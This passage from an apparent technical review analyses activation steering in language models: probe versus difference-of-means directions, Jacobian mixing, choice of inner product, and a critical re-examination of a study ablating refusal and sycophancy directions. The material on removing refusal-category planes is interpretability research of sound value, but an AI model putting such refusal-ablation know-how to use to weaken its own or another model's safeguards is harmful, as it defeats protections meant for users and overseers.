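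The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but this result was less stable. Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of the discrepancy to using different texts for probing and steering.

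The same experiment tests the cosine rule within a single concept. If only the component along Δμ affects behaviour, the effect of any push should be proportional to its cosine with Δμ, after allowing for the push's strength. The predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions in each combination. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In Gemma, one direction was predicted to have 33% of the difference of means' effect on truthfulness, but it had 64%. This is good evidence for rough proportionality in the behaviour that the edit targets, but it does not show whether the rule extends to a second behaviour.

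A probe's direction is sometimes close to the difference of means. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), probes trained with logistic regression had average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 with the difference of means for compassion in two models. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate. But the directions near the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's series had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. Regularisation probably explains part of the gap, since a strong penalty on a probe's weights pulls it towards the difference of means.

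### When later layers mix directions

Even if writing and reading match at the layer of the edit, the model usually produces the behaviour many layers later. For a small push, the effect of the intervening layers is approximately

change in the later activation ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix called the Jacobian. It is a table of sensitivities: the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the later activation's coordinate i per unit of a very small change in the earlier activation's coordinate j. In a purely linear network the Jacobian is the same for every input. In a transformer it varies with the text, and the approximation gets worse as the push grows. The reading at the later layer changes by about α(w·Jv), so the third premise amounts to assuming that J is the identity matrix, or a multiple of it.

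Now let

J = [[1, 0], [0.7, 1]]

with v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, so the cosine rule predicts no side effect. But Jv = (1, 0.7), and therefore w·Jv = 0.7. The ones on the diagonal represent the residual stream carrying each coordinate forward unchanged. The 0.7 represents a later layer that reads the first coordinate and adds 0.7 times its value to the second. The reverse effect is zero, because no layer copies the second coordinate into the first. Mixing can thus make side effects one-way even if the model writes and reads each behaviour along the same axis.

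Later layers can also cancel an overlap. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and the lower-left entry of J is −0.75, then Jv = (1, −0.75) and w·Jv = 0, although the cosine between v and w is 0.6.

Because w·Jv equals (Jᵀw)·v, we can carry the readout backwards instead of carrying the push forwards. In the first example, the behaviour's readout at the layer of the edit is Jᵀw = (0.7, 1), not w. Viewed from that layer, mixing is another mismatch between writing and reading.

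Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a prediction of this kind on individual words. They averaged the Jacobian over many passages of text and used it to map each word's output vector back to an earlier layer. This gave the direction at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. Steering towards "dog" should then raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", in proportion to each vector's inner product with the vector for "dog". In 19 language models, they steered towards 300 words at about half depth and compared predicted and measured shifts in log-probability across 1,500 candidate words. The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when they shuffled the words.

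This shows that a linear approximation can rank side effects quite well across about half the layers of a model. The setting was favourable, though, because Murphy and Brostow steered along the carried-back readouts, so writing and reading matched by design, and because the probability of one word is much simpler than a behaviour such as flattery. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the Jacobian comes from the model's local behaviour and needs no fitting to a prediction task. Ong and colleagues instead fitted a linear map between two layers to activations from unsteered text.

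*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) offers more direct evidence that what an added vector represents changes from layer to layer. Steering vectors for reasoning worked about equally well at different layers, but cosine similarities showed that a vector added at an early layer had not turned into the later layer's own steering vector by the time it reached that layer. Different layers may have offered different ways to improve reasoning, so the result does not isolate the effect of mixing. It still suggests that a direction measured at one layer is a poor guide to the effect of an edit at another.

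Murphy and Brostow also give a mathematical reason to trust dot products between readouts and pushes more than cosines between pushes. Suppose someone doubled the second coordinate of every activation and adjusted the layers that read and write it to keep the model's outputs the same. The cosine between v_A and v_B in the earlier example would fall from 0.6 to 0.35, but w_B·v_A would still be 0.5 and w_A·v_B would still be 0. Real transformers allow fewer such changes because their layers read the residual stream through a normalisation step. Murphy and Brostow prove that RMSNorm, a common version of this step, permits only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, all of which preserve cosines. The angles in such a model are therefore not arbitrary, but they still do not determine the side effects.

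### Three meanings of entanglement

Researchers use "entanglement" to mean at least three things. *Geometric overlap* is the similarity of two directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), for example, uses cosine similarity to measure how entangled concepts such as "beard" are in models of celebrity photographs. *Correlation* means that two concepts tend to occur together in the data, as December and Christmas do. *Causal dependence* means that changing one concept inside the model changes the other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts "causally separable" if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other.

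Each can occur without the other two. In the following constructed cases, v_A is always (1, 0):

| | Overlap only | Correlation only | Causal dependence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| w_A | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| w_B | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| J | identity | identity | [[1, 0], [0.7, 1]] |
| Cosine of v_A and v_B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of A and B in the input text | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
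| Change in B's reading per unit of steering along v_A | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the case of overlap alone, each readout is orthogonal to the other behaviour's direction, so a unit push along v_A does not change B's reading, even though it raises the activation's component along v_B by 0.6. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that when features compete for the same directions, modifying one "inevitably perturbs others". In this case, that is true of the activation's components but not of B's reading.

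Costa and Tolooshams describe another way for overlap to have no consequences, which is that the two features are never active together. They define effective interference as

I = ρ · π · M

where ρ is the cosine of the two decoder vectors, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. If π is zero, so is I, whatever the cosine. This is a useful measure for ordinary text but not a guarantee for edits, since steering can add A's direction at exactly the tokens where B is active.

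Two features can be correlated without their directions overlapping if the model has enough dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks gave correlated features orthogonal directions when there was room, and placed them close together only when space was short. Prieto and colleagues found a similar pattern. When their network had to compress 10,000 words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training penalised large weights.

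Correlation between concepts can also make a researcher's estimated directions overlap when the model's own directions do not. Suppose the model stores A and B along orthogonal unit vectors, but B appears in 80% of the prompts that express A and in 20% of those that do not. The difference of means for A is then v_A + 0.6v_B, and its cosine with v_B is about 0.51. Steering along this estimate will raise B. Using prompts in which B is equally common with and without A would remove this side effect, but not one that later layers produce.

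The Jacobian example is a case of causal dependence alone. The correlation in the table refers to the text that the model reads. The same layers process ordinary activations, so B's later reading would rise with A even without an edit. The model's outputs could therefore show a correlation that its inputs lack.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar result in two small language models. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could control how strongly these concepts were correlated. By standard correlational measures, most sparse-autoencoder features responded to only one concept. Yet steering the best feature for one concept often changed several other concepts.

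They also checked whether features interact, meaning that the effect of steering one depends on whether another is steered too, and found almost no interaction. This does not establish that the features are independent. In a linear model, steering along two directions at once changes a reading by α₁(w·v₁) + α₂(w·v₂), so the effects always add exactly, even if both edits disturb a behaviour that neither should affect.

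## How the choice of inner product changes the angles

All the angles so far have come from the ordinary dot product, also known as the Euclidean inner product. Other inner products exist, and each gives its own angles. Any symmetric matrix G for which uᵀGu is positive for every non-zero u defines an inner product uᵀGv and a cosine:

cos_G(u, v) = uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv)

When G is the identity matrix, this is the usual cosine similarity. When G = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) still have length 1, but their inner product is 0.5, so they are 60° apart instead of 90°. For any two directions that do not lie on one line, we can choose G to make the angle between them any value strictly between 0° and 180°.

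*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by how much structure they require. Cosines and principal angles require an inner product, but finding the rank of a subspace or checking whether one subspace contains another does not. Two behaviour planes with an overlap score of 1 are therefore the same plane and score 1 under every inner product, but planes that score 0 under one inner product may score well above 0 under another.

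### What training leaves undetermined

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, generalizes the earlier example of doubling one coordinate of every activation. If a layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves its output unchanged for any invertible matrix D, but the dot product in the new coordinates equals the inner product with G = DᵀD in the old ones. When Cain made such changes to two small image classifiers, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 in one classifier and 0.05 in the other.

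Murphy and Brostow prove that, in transformers that use RMSNorm, no such change to the residual stream can alter cosines. Yao and colleagues point out that there is much more freedom in the query and key vectors inside an attention head, whose dot products determine how much one token draws on another. Transforming the queries and keys in compensating ways changes the angles among the keys without affecting the residual stream or the model's outputs.

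Murphy and Brostow's proof does not single out the dot product, though, because the changes it permits also preserve the cosines from other natural choices of G, including those based on the covariance of the activations. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers a partial defence of the dot product. It argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal in the Euclidean sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

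### Uneven variation and a shared mean

The main argument against the dot product is that activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary far more along some directions than others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors one layer adds to Llama's residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between adjacent layers' contributions at different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033. Uniformly random directions would give 0.016, so a significance test that assumes such directions would flag too many pairs.

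A shared mean is a separate problem, because it can raise the cosine between unrelated activations. Suppose every activation is the sum of the same vector m and an individual part one third as long, and that the individual parts are orthogonal to m and to one another. Any two activations then have a cosine of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, whatever their texts are about. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The model's final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats and quantum mechanics, had an average cosine of 0.9999.

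Researchers often measure anisotropy by the average cosine between random pairs of activations, as *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) explains. A high value may come mostly from the mean activation, so *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) gives the average cosine both before and after centring the activations.

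Taking a difference of means cancels the shared mean m, so m does not inflate the cosines between concept directions. Uneven variation still affects them, because chance differences between two sets of prompts tend to be largest along the directions in which activations vary most. Two unrelated concept directions can therefore both have large components along those directions.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales activation space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. If μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix, the whitened activation is Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ). The dot product of two whitened directions equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v, so whitening amounts to choosing G = Σ⁻¹:

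cos_white(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The inner product defined by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations measures a shift relative to their usual spread. A shift of 5 is small along a principal component with a standard deviation of 10, and very large along one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

If Σ is the within-group covariance and u is a concept's difference of means, then Σ⁻¹u is Fisher's linear discriminant, a linear probe for that concept. The whitened inner product (Σ⁻¹u)·v is the change in the probe's reading per unit of steering along v, so it is a sensible choice for predicting what a good probe will read. Predicting behaviour is harder, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probing directions were not the best steering directions.

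The inverse covariance is hard to estimate. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used 600 activations per layer and added 0.001 to each diagonal entry of Σ. After centring, 600 activations vary along at most 599 directions, far fewer than the dimensions of the model's activation space. In every other direction the estimated variance is just the added 0.001, so the inverse gives that direction a weight of 1,000. The whitened cosine between the study's two directions fell from 0.47 in the first layer of a 3-billion-parameter model to −0.23 near the end, and the added constant may account for some of that trend.

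### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product based on meaning. They started from the last step of a language model, which combines a vector λ(x) for the context x with an output vector γ(y) for each word y:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it cannot determine the angles between the output vectors.

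Park and colleagues therefore added the requirement that the inner product make every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal, and they call such an inner product causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because one word cannot undergo both.

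To find such an inner product, they assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. A simplified version of the argument shows where this leads. Suppose each output vector is a sum of d separable concepts,

γ = c₁g₁ + … + c_d g_d

where the strengths cᵢ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If L is the matrix with columns g₁, …, g_d, then Cov(γ) = LLᵀ. Since Lᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹L is the identity matrix, gᵢᵀCov(γ)⁻¹gⱼ = 0 for any two different concepts. This gives the inner product

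⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v

The formula is whitening again, but it uses the covariance of output vectors across the vocabulary instead of the covariance of activations across texts. It is one of a family of possible formulas, because the full argument leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting them.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages. To their surprise, the dot product also worked fairly well in this model, though it gave high cosines between word frequency and many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

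If g is the output direction of one concept, this result means that the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹g has zero dot product with the output direction of every separable concept, so adding it should not affect those concepts. When Park and colleagues added the vector for gender to λ(x), "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but "King" did not. The steering had no measured side effect, but the test covered only a single word at the model's last step. They did not extend the method to intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. If superposition gives a model more than d separable concepts, some of their directions will overlap under any inner product.

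Near-orthogonality after whitening may also reveal little about how concepts are related. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality in this line of work appears "practically everywhere", even where it should not. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) provides a test with mathematical concepts, some of which are special cases of others. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, its measurements imply a cosine of about 0.08 to 0.10 between a concept and its parent and about 0.02 between unrelated concepts, so whitening made closely related concepts look almost unrelated.

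Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, replaced the fixed inner product with a measure that depends on the context. Under this measure, two context vectors are close if they produce similar next-word probabilities. When a context vector shifts by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after the shift is approximately ½δᵀCov(γ | x)δ, where the covariance weights each word by its current probability. The covariance is not inverted here because the formula measures how much a shift changes the output.

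### Side effects as a quadratic cost

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea inside the model. The method scales the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1, then looks for an edited activation x of length 1 that has a chosen cosine α with d. Many points satisfy both conditions, just as many places on Earth share a latitude. The method selects the one that disturbs other features least.

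If f is the direction of another feature, the edit changes its reading by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all other features gives

cost = (x − h)ᵀ E[ffᵀ] (x − h)

Nobody has a complete list of features, so they replaced E[ffᵀ] with the second-moment matrix of the activations, Σ = E[hhᵀ], estimated from 100,000 tokens of web text:

cost = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Their justification is that activations are sums of features, so features that are often and strongly active contribute most to Σ, and disturbing them incurs the largest penalty. The substitution relies on the second premise of the cosine argument, that writing and reading directions match. The second moment equals the covariance plus μμᵀ, so a large shared mean μ increases the penalty for disturbing activations along its direction.

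If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the cost is proportional to squared distance. The cheapest edit is then a plain rotation of h towards d within the plane that contains both:

x = αd + √(1 − α²) · (h − (d·h)d) / ‖h − (d·h)d‖

Nguyen and colleagues prove that rotation is also best in two worst-case versions of the problem. In the first, the other features can lie anywhere orthogonal to d. In the second, they can overlap with d by up to a small amount. The condition on x fixes the change along d, so an editor can only minimise the rest of the change, which rotation does. A different edit can therefore do better than rotation only if Σ contains useful information about where the other features lie.

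Two results are relevant to whether it does. On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But this analysis pooled two steering methods at many strengths. Stronger steering moves activations further, which raises the cost and usually lowers accuracy, so plain squared distance might correlate just as well. Nguyen and colleagues did not report that comparison.

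Comparing with rotation is a more direct test because both methods keep the activation's length fixed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the six benchmarks and a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Plain rotation | Minimising the second-moment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 | 72.17 |

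Accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell slightly in the other two. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so Gemma's gain of 0.29 points equals fewer than two questions in 600. Nearly all of it came from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where accuracy rose from 83.39 to 85.21. GSM8K scores also rose in the other three models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. This may be a real benefit, but a larger test would be needed to confirm it.

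The experiment gives little evidence that Σ improves on plain rotation, though it may understate the effect of the cost because Nguyen and colleagues took only one optimisation step away from the rotated activation. Keeping the activation's length fixed is also not always best. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that, at the highest steering strength tested, models predicted ordinary text better when the edit also lengthened the activation by 20%.

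### Two choices with opposite weights

Whitening weights a push by Σ⁻¹, and the cost weights it by Σ. Directions in which activations vary little count most under whitening and least under the cost. Suppose the activations have zero mean, so that covariance and second moment coincide, with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (0.8, −0.6) then have three very different cosines:

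| Inner product | Cosine of u and v | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened, G = Σ⁻¹ | −0.97 | 165° |
| Euclidean, G = I | 0.28 | 74° |
| Second-moment, G = Σ | 0.99 | 9° |

The two weightings also lead to different edits. Suppose an editor wants to raise the reading u·h by 1 and can choose any push. The push with the smallest second-moment penalty is about (0.02, 1.64), almost entirely along the second axis. If the penalty uses Σ⁻¹ instead, the best push is about (1.24, 0.01), almost entirely along the first.

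Either weighting is defensible, depending on the editor's goal. Weighting by Σ⁻¹ measures how unusual a push is compared with the normal spread of activations, which suits an editor who wants to keep activations within their usual range. Weighting by Σ estimates how much a push disturbs the features that ordinary text uses most, which suits an editor who wants to protect general ability. Neither matrix describes the later layers, which may amplify a low-variance direction or ignore a high-variance one, so only experiments can show whether whitened cosines predict side effects better than raw ones.

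## Overlap and closeness to the model's decision as predictors

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the raw angles between behaviour planes predict side effects. They measured the overlap between pairs of planes, ablated one plane of each pair, and recorded how the other behaviour changed. In their abstract, they conclude that side effects tend to be larger when the two planes overlap more and when the ablated plane lies closer to the directions that carry the model's decision. Their tables support both claims in some models, but the evidence is weaker and less consistent than the abstract suggests.

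### The experiment

The study covers six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The behaviours it examines are narrow. Five are categories of refusal, such as refusing requests that involve copyright or deception, and five are categories of sycophancy, divided by whether the user's statements are about geography, history, mathematics, science or opinion. A separate run used eight categories of refusal prompts from existing datasets. The study therefore tests whether an edit can change one variety of a behaviour without changing the others, but not whether an edit to sycophancy changes refusal.

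For the main refusal data, GPT-4 and Gemini wrote 100 requests per category. Each request appeared once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and each pair of prompts gave one contrast vector. Sixty requests per category were used to estimate the planes, and another 20 to measure effects.

To measure effects, the researchers used a neutral version of each prompt that asked the model to begin with one of two words, REFUSE or COMPLY. They recorded the margin

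μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

which is the logarithm of the odds of one verdict against the other. A change of 1 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, and a change of 4 does so by about 55. The entry in row i and column j of the cross-effect matrix is the average change in the margin on category j's prompts when the researchers ablate category i's plane. Diagonal entries are intended effects and all other entries are side effects.

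Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions most correlated with the model's choice, since all refusal categories share the same two answers. To find these directions, they pooled the contrast vectors from all categories, ran PCA, and ranked the components by how strongly each one's scores correlated with the margin. The top two components span the decision subspace. With these two directions as the columns of V, they replaced the centred contrasts Δ by

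Δ(I − VVᵀ)

and fitted the category planes again. The overlap that remains is called residual overlap.

Because the contrasts are centred, the decision subspace describes how requests vary around the average difference between the comply and refuse versions, and it may miss part of the decision itself. The researchers removed this subspace from the planes only when they measured overlap and used the original planes for the ablations, so the overlap score and the side effect come from different versions of each plane.

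### Overlap and the size of side effects

The table gives results for the three smaller models on the main refusal data, averaged over the last 12 layers. The chance level of the overlap score is about 0.0005.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap before removing the decision subspace | 0.833 | 0.246 | 0.301 |
| Residual overlap | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Mean intended effect | 4.06 | 5.03 | 3.11 |
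| Mean side effect | 3.71 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Largest side effect of each ablation, averaged | 4.61 | 5.11 | 3.20 |
| Rank correlation of residual overlap with size of side effect | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The average side effect was 91% to 96% as large as the intended effect, and the average ablation changed at least one other category more than its own. Weaker edits did not reduce the side effects relative to the intended effect. In one test on Llama, removing a tenth of the component in a plane changed the intended category by 0.17 and the most affected other category by 0.20, while removing all of it changed them by 2.20 and 2.50.

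Sharma and colleagues write that overlap is high before they remove the decision subspace, and they attribute this to a decision mechanism that the categories share. The averages fit this explanation only in Llama. In Gemma and Mistral, overlap rose slightly after the removal. Overlap can rise because PCA refills each plane with the next-largest components, which the categories may also share.

The correlations are positive in all three models but modest. Judging by their squares, overlap accounts for about 21% of the variance in the ranking of side effects in Llama, 10% in Mistral and 3% in Gemma. Each correlation uses 240 points, but these come from only ten pairs of categories, each counted in both directions and at 12 layers. The published confidence intervals (0.03 to 0.29 for Gemma) would be too narrow if they were calculated as though the points were independent.

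Some of the correlation could also reflect depth, since overlap and side effects both tend to be larger in later layers. Depth probably does not explain all of it, because the correlation is also positive within a single layer. In the tables for the eighth layer from the output, the ordinary correlation across the 20 ordered pairs is 0.36 in Llama and 0.29 in each of the other two models.

### Decision coupling

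Overlap cannot explain asymmetric side effects, because the score is the same in both directions. In Gemma's sycophancy data, the planes for opinions and science have an overlap of 0.44. Ablating the opinion plane lowered the sycophancy margin on science by 7.13, but ablating the science plane raised the margin on opinions by 1.72.

Sharma and colleagues attribute such differences to decision coupling, which is how close the ablated plane lies to the decision subspace. They measure it by the principal angles between the two, where smaller angles mean stronger coupling. The planes compared must be the original ones, since after the removal every plane is at right angles to the decision subspace.

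Geometry gives good reason to expect coupling to matter. Suppose the verdict depends on a readout w, a unit vector in the decision subspace. The bound derived earlier for ablation implies that removing a plane A from an activation h changes the reading by at most cos θ₁ · ‖Aᵀh‖, where θ₁ is now the smallest angle between A and the decision subspace. The maximum change falls from about 98% of the length removed at 10° to about 17% at 80°. Coupling depends on the source plane and not the target plane, so it can differ between an edit from A to B and one from B to A.

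When Sharma and colleagues grouped pairs by overlap and angle, strong side effects appeared mainly where overlap was high and the angle was small. Overlap had little relation to effect size among sources far from the decision subspace. They describe this as a joint condition in which overlap shows where side effects are possible and coupling affects how large they are.

The evidence in the sycophancy tables is mixed on whether coupling alone predicts side effects. Each angle below is the smallest angle between a plane and the decision subspace, and each effect is the average of the published sizes over the four other categories. All values are for the eighth layer from the output.

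| Ablated category | Llama: angle | Llama: side effect | Gemma: angle | Gemma: side effect | Mistral: angle | Mistral: side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 16.8° | 3.3 | 46.9° | 1.5 | 79.7° | 5.0 |
| History | 16.8° | 3.4 | 73.8° | 2.3 | 74.1° | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | 11.2° | 6.5 | 78.6° | 3.2 | 61.1° | 8.1 |
| Science | 7.7° | 6.1 | 72.1° | 0.6 | 81.2° | 5.8 |
| Opinions | 31.6° | 1.5 | 44.2° | 7.5 | 71.8° | 8.4 |

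In Llama, the two planes closest to the decision subspace have the largest side effects and the farthest has the smallest, which fits the account well. In Gemma, the opinion plane is the closest and has by far the largest side effects, but the geography plane is nearly as close and has small effects. Mistral's science plane is almost orthogonal to the decision subspace, yet ablating it changed the other categories by 5.8 on average.

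The main refusal data contain sharper exceptions. In Mistral, the plane closest to the decision subspace, at 35°, had an average side effect of 0.5, while planes at 56° and 65° averaged 16.8 and 15.2. In Llama, all five planes lie within 6° to 10° of the decision subspace, so their coupling hardly differs and gives the theory little basis for predicting differences in side effects. Correlation with the margin is only a proxy for influence on it, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A direction can correlate with the verdict without affecting it, and one that affects the verdict equally on every prompt would show no correlation.

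### One readout for every target

All refusal categories share one measure, the odds of REFUSE against COMPLY, and their prompts share a template and end with the same question. These similarities offer a simpler explanation for much of the asymmetry and part of the weak correlations. Sharma and colleagues do not propose this explanation, but it follows from their design and published tables. By the formula derived earlier, ablating plane A changes the shared measure by −(Aᵀw)·(Aᵀh), where w is the same vector for every target category. The target's own plane does not appear in the formula, so a target can make a difference only through h, the activations on its prompts. If those activations have similar components in A across categories, ablating A will have about the same effect on every category.

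Sharma and colleagues' table for Gemma on the existing refusal prompts shows this pattern clearly. The last column below gives the smallest and largest side effects, ignoring sign, across the seven other categories.

| Ablated category | Smallest angle to decision subspace | Highest overlap with any other category | Range of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 81.0° | 0.10 | 0.49–0.77 |
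| Hate and harassment | 53.7° | 0.49 | 0.54–0.85 |
| Illegal goods | 80.6° | 0.68 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Non-violent crimes | 10.1° | 0.49 | 0.33–0.98 |
| Sexual content | 44.2° | 0.10 | 3.74–4.01 |
| Violence | 68.2° | 0.11 | 2.53–2.92 |
| Cybercrime | 70.5° | 0.08 | 1.24–1.60 |
| Other illegal acts | 81.0° | 0.68 | 0.52–0.94 |

The choice of which plane to ablate (the row in the table) accounts for about 99% of the variance in the size of the 56 side effects. That leaves about 1% for anything that depends on the particular pair, including overlap. Ablating the sexual-content plane has the largest side effects, although its overlap with any other plane is at most 0.10. The two planes with an overlap of 0.68 changed each other's categories by only 0.14 and 0.94. Across the whole table, the correlation between overlap and effect size is about −0.21.

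The angle does not explain the differences between rows either. The plane for non-violent crimes is only 10° from the decision subspace, but its effects are among the smaller ones.

The same calculation on the main refusal data, again at the eighth layer from the output, gives 98% for Gemma and over 99% for Mistral, but only about 21% for Llama. This may be why overlap predicts best in Llama, where side effects vary more from target to target.

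On this reading, most of the asymmetry in Gemma and Mistral comes from some ablations having larger effects than others on every prompt. Sharma and colleagues call the categories with broad effects "upstream control points". That term suggests an order of processing, but they ablated all the planes at the same layer and did not test whether one category's computation feeds into another's.

Ablating a plane did not reliably reduce the behaviour it was named after. In Gemma's sycophancy data, removing the history plane lowered the sycophancy margin on history by 3.06, but removing the geography plane raised the margin on geography by 1.29. A behaviour plane from centred contrasts is a set of directions along which examples vary, and removing it is not the same as reducing the behaviour.

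### Shared and private directions

Sharma and colleagues also tried to find out which part of a plane causes the side effects. For two planes with bases B₁ and B₂, they computed the singular value decomposition of B₁ᵀB₂ and kept each pair of matched directions whose cosine was at least 0.5 (an angle of 60° or less). They added the two vectors in each pair and rescaled the sum to unit length to get a shared direction. They then removed the shared directions from each plane, which left the part private to that category.

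If shared directions carry the side effects, ablating them should change both categories and ablating a private part should mainly change its own. One pair in Llama, deception and sexual content, had one shared direction and one private direction for each category:

| Direction ablated | Change for deception | Change for sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Private to deception | 0.29 | 0.28 |
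| Private to sexual content | 2.67 | 2.64 |

The direction private to sexual content changed both categories equally, and by about three times as much as the shared direction did. In a Gemma example, a part private to deception changed the deception category by 4.38 and the harmful-requests category by 4.09. Sharma and colleagues interpret the decomposition as often consistent with shared directions causing the side effects. These numbers are evidence against that interpretation, at least for these pairs. We would expect such results if both categories depend on the same readout and each direction's effect depends mostly on how that readout responds to it.

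### How far the result depends on analysis choices

The choice of two dimensions per plane has a large influence on selectivity, the ratio of the intended effect to the average side effect. These are the results for Gemma at the eighth layer from the output:

| Rank | Intended effect | Side effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

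Sharma and colleagues present rank 2 as a balance between strength and selectivity, but someone who mainly wanted to limit side effects would choose rank 1. The finding that side effects nearly match intended effects depends partly on the choice of rank-2 ablation. Adding a third dimension increased the side effects without increasing the intended effect.

The number of decision directions removed before measuring overlap matters even more. The ablations do not use this setting, so the side effects stay exactly the same and only the overlap scores change. The ordinary correlations between the two were:

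| Decision directions removed | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

In Llama, the correlation almost vanishes when four directions are removed, although the mean overlap is 0.63, close to the 0.67 when two are removed. Sharma and colleagues argue that removing three or more takes out too much, because the first two components carry nearly all the variance related to the decision. They may be right, but it may also be that overlap predicts side effects largely because some decision-related variation remains in the planes, and that the prediction fails once it is gone. The data are consistent with both explanations. Sharma and colleagues say they chose two directions partly because this setting gives a strong correlation, so the headline correlations are not an independent test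 of the method.

Sharma and colleagues tested how well 60 requests determine a plane by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the original requests, with repeats allowed, and running the whole procedure again. At the eighth layer from the output, a category's re-estimated planes had an average overlap of 0.686 in Llama, 0.402 in Gemma and 0.331 in Mistral. The researchers call the planes stable because these values are 700 to 1,500 times the chance level.

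The overlap between different categories is a stricter comparison. The main results table averages over 12 layers, so it is not directly comparable with the bootstrap, but another table in the paper gives overlaps at the bootstrap's layer of 0.538 in Llama and 0.306 in both Gemma and Mistral. A category's plane therefore overlaps with a re-estimate of itself only slightly more than with another category's plane (0.331 against 0.306 in Mistral). Bootstrap samples also share many of the same requests, so planes estimated from entirely separate requests would probably overlap even less.

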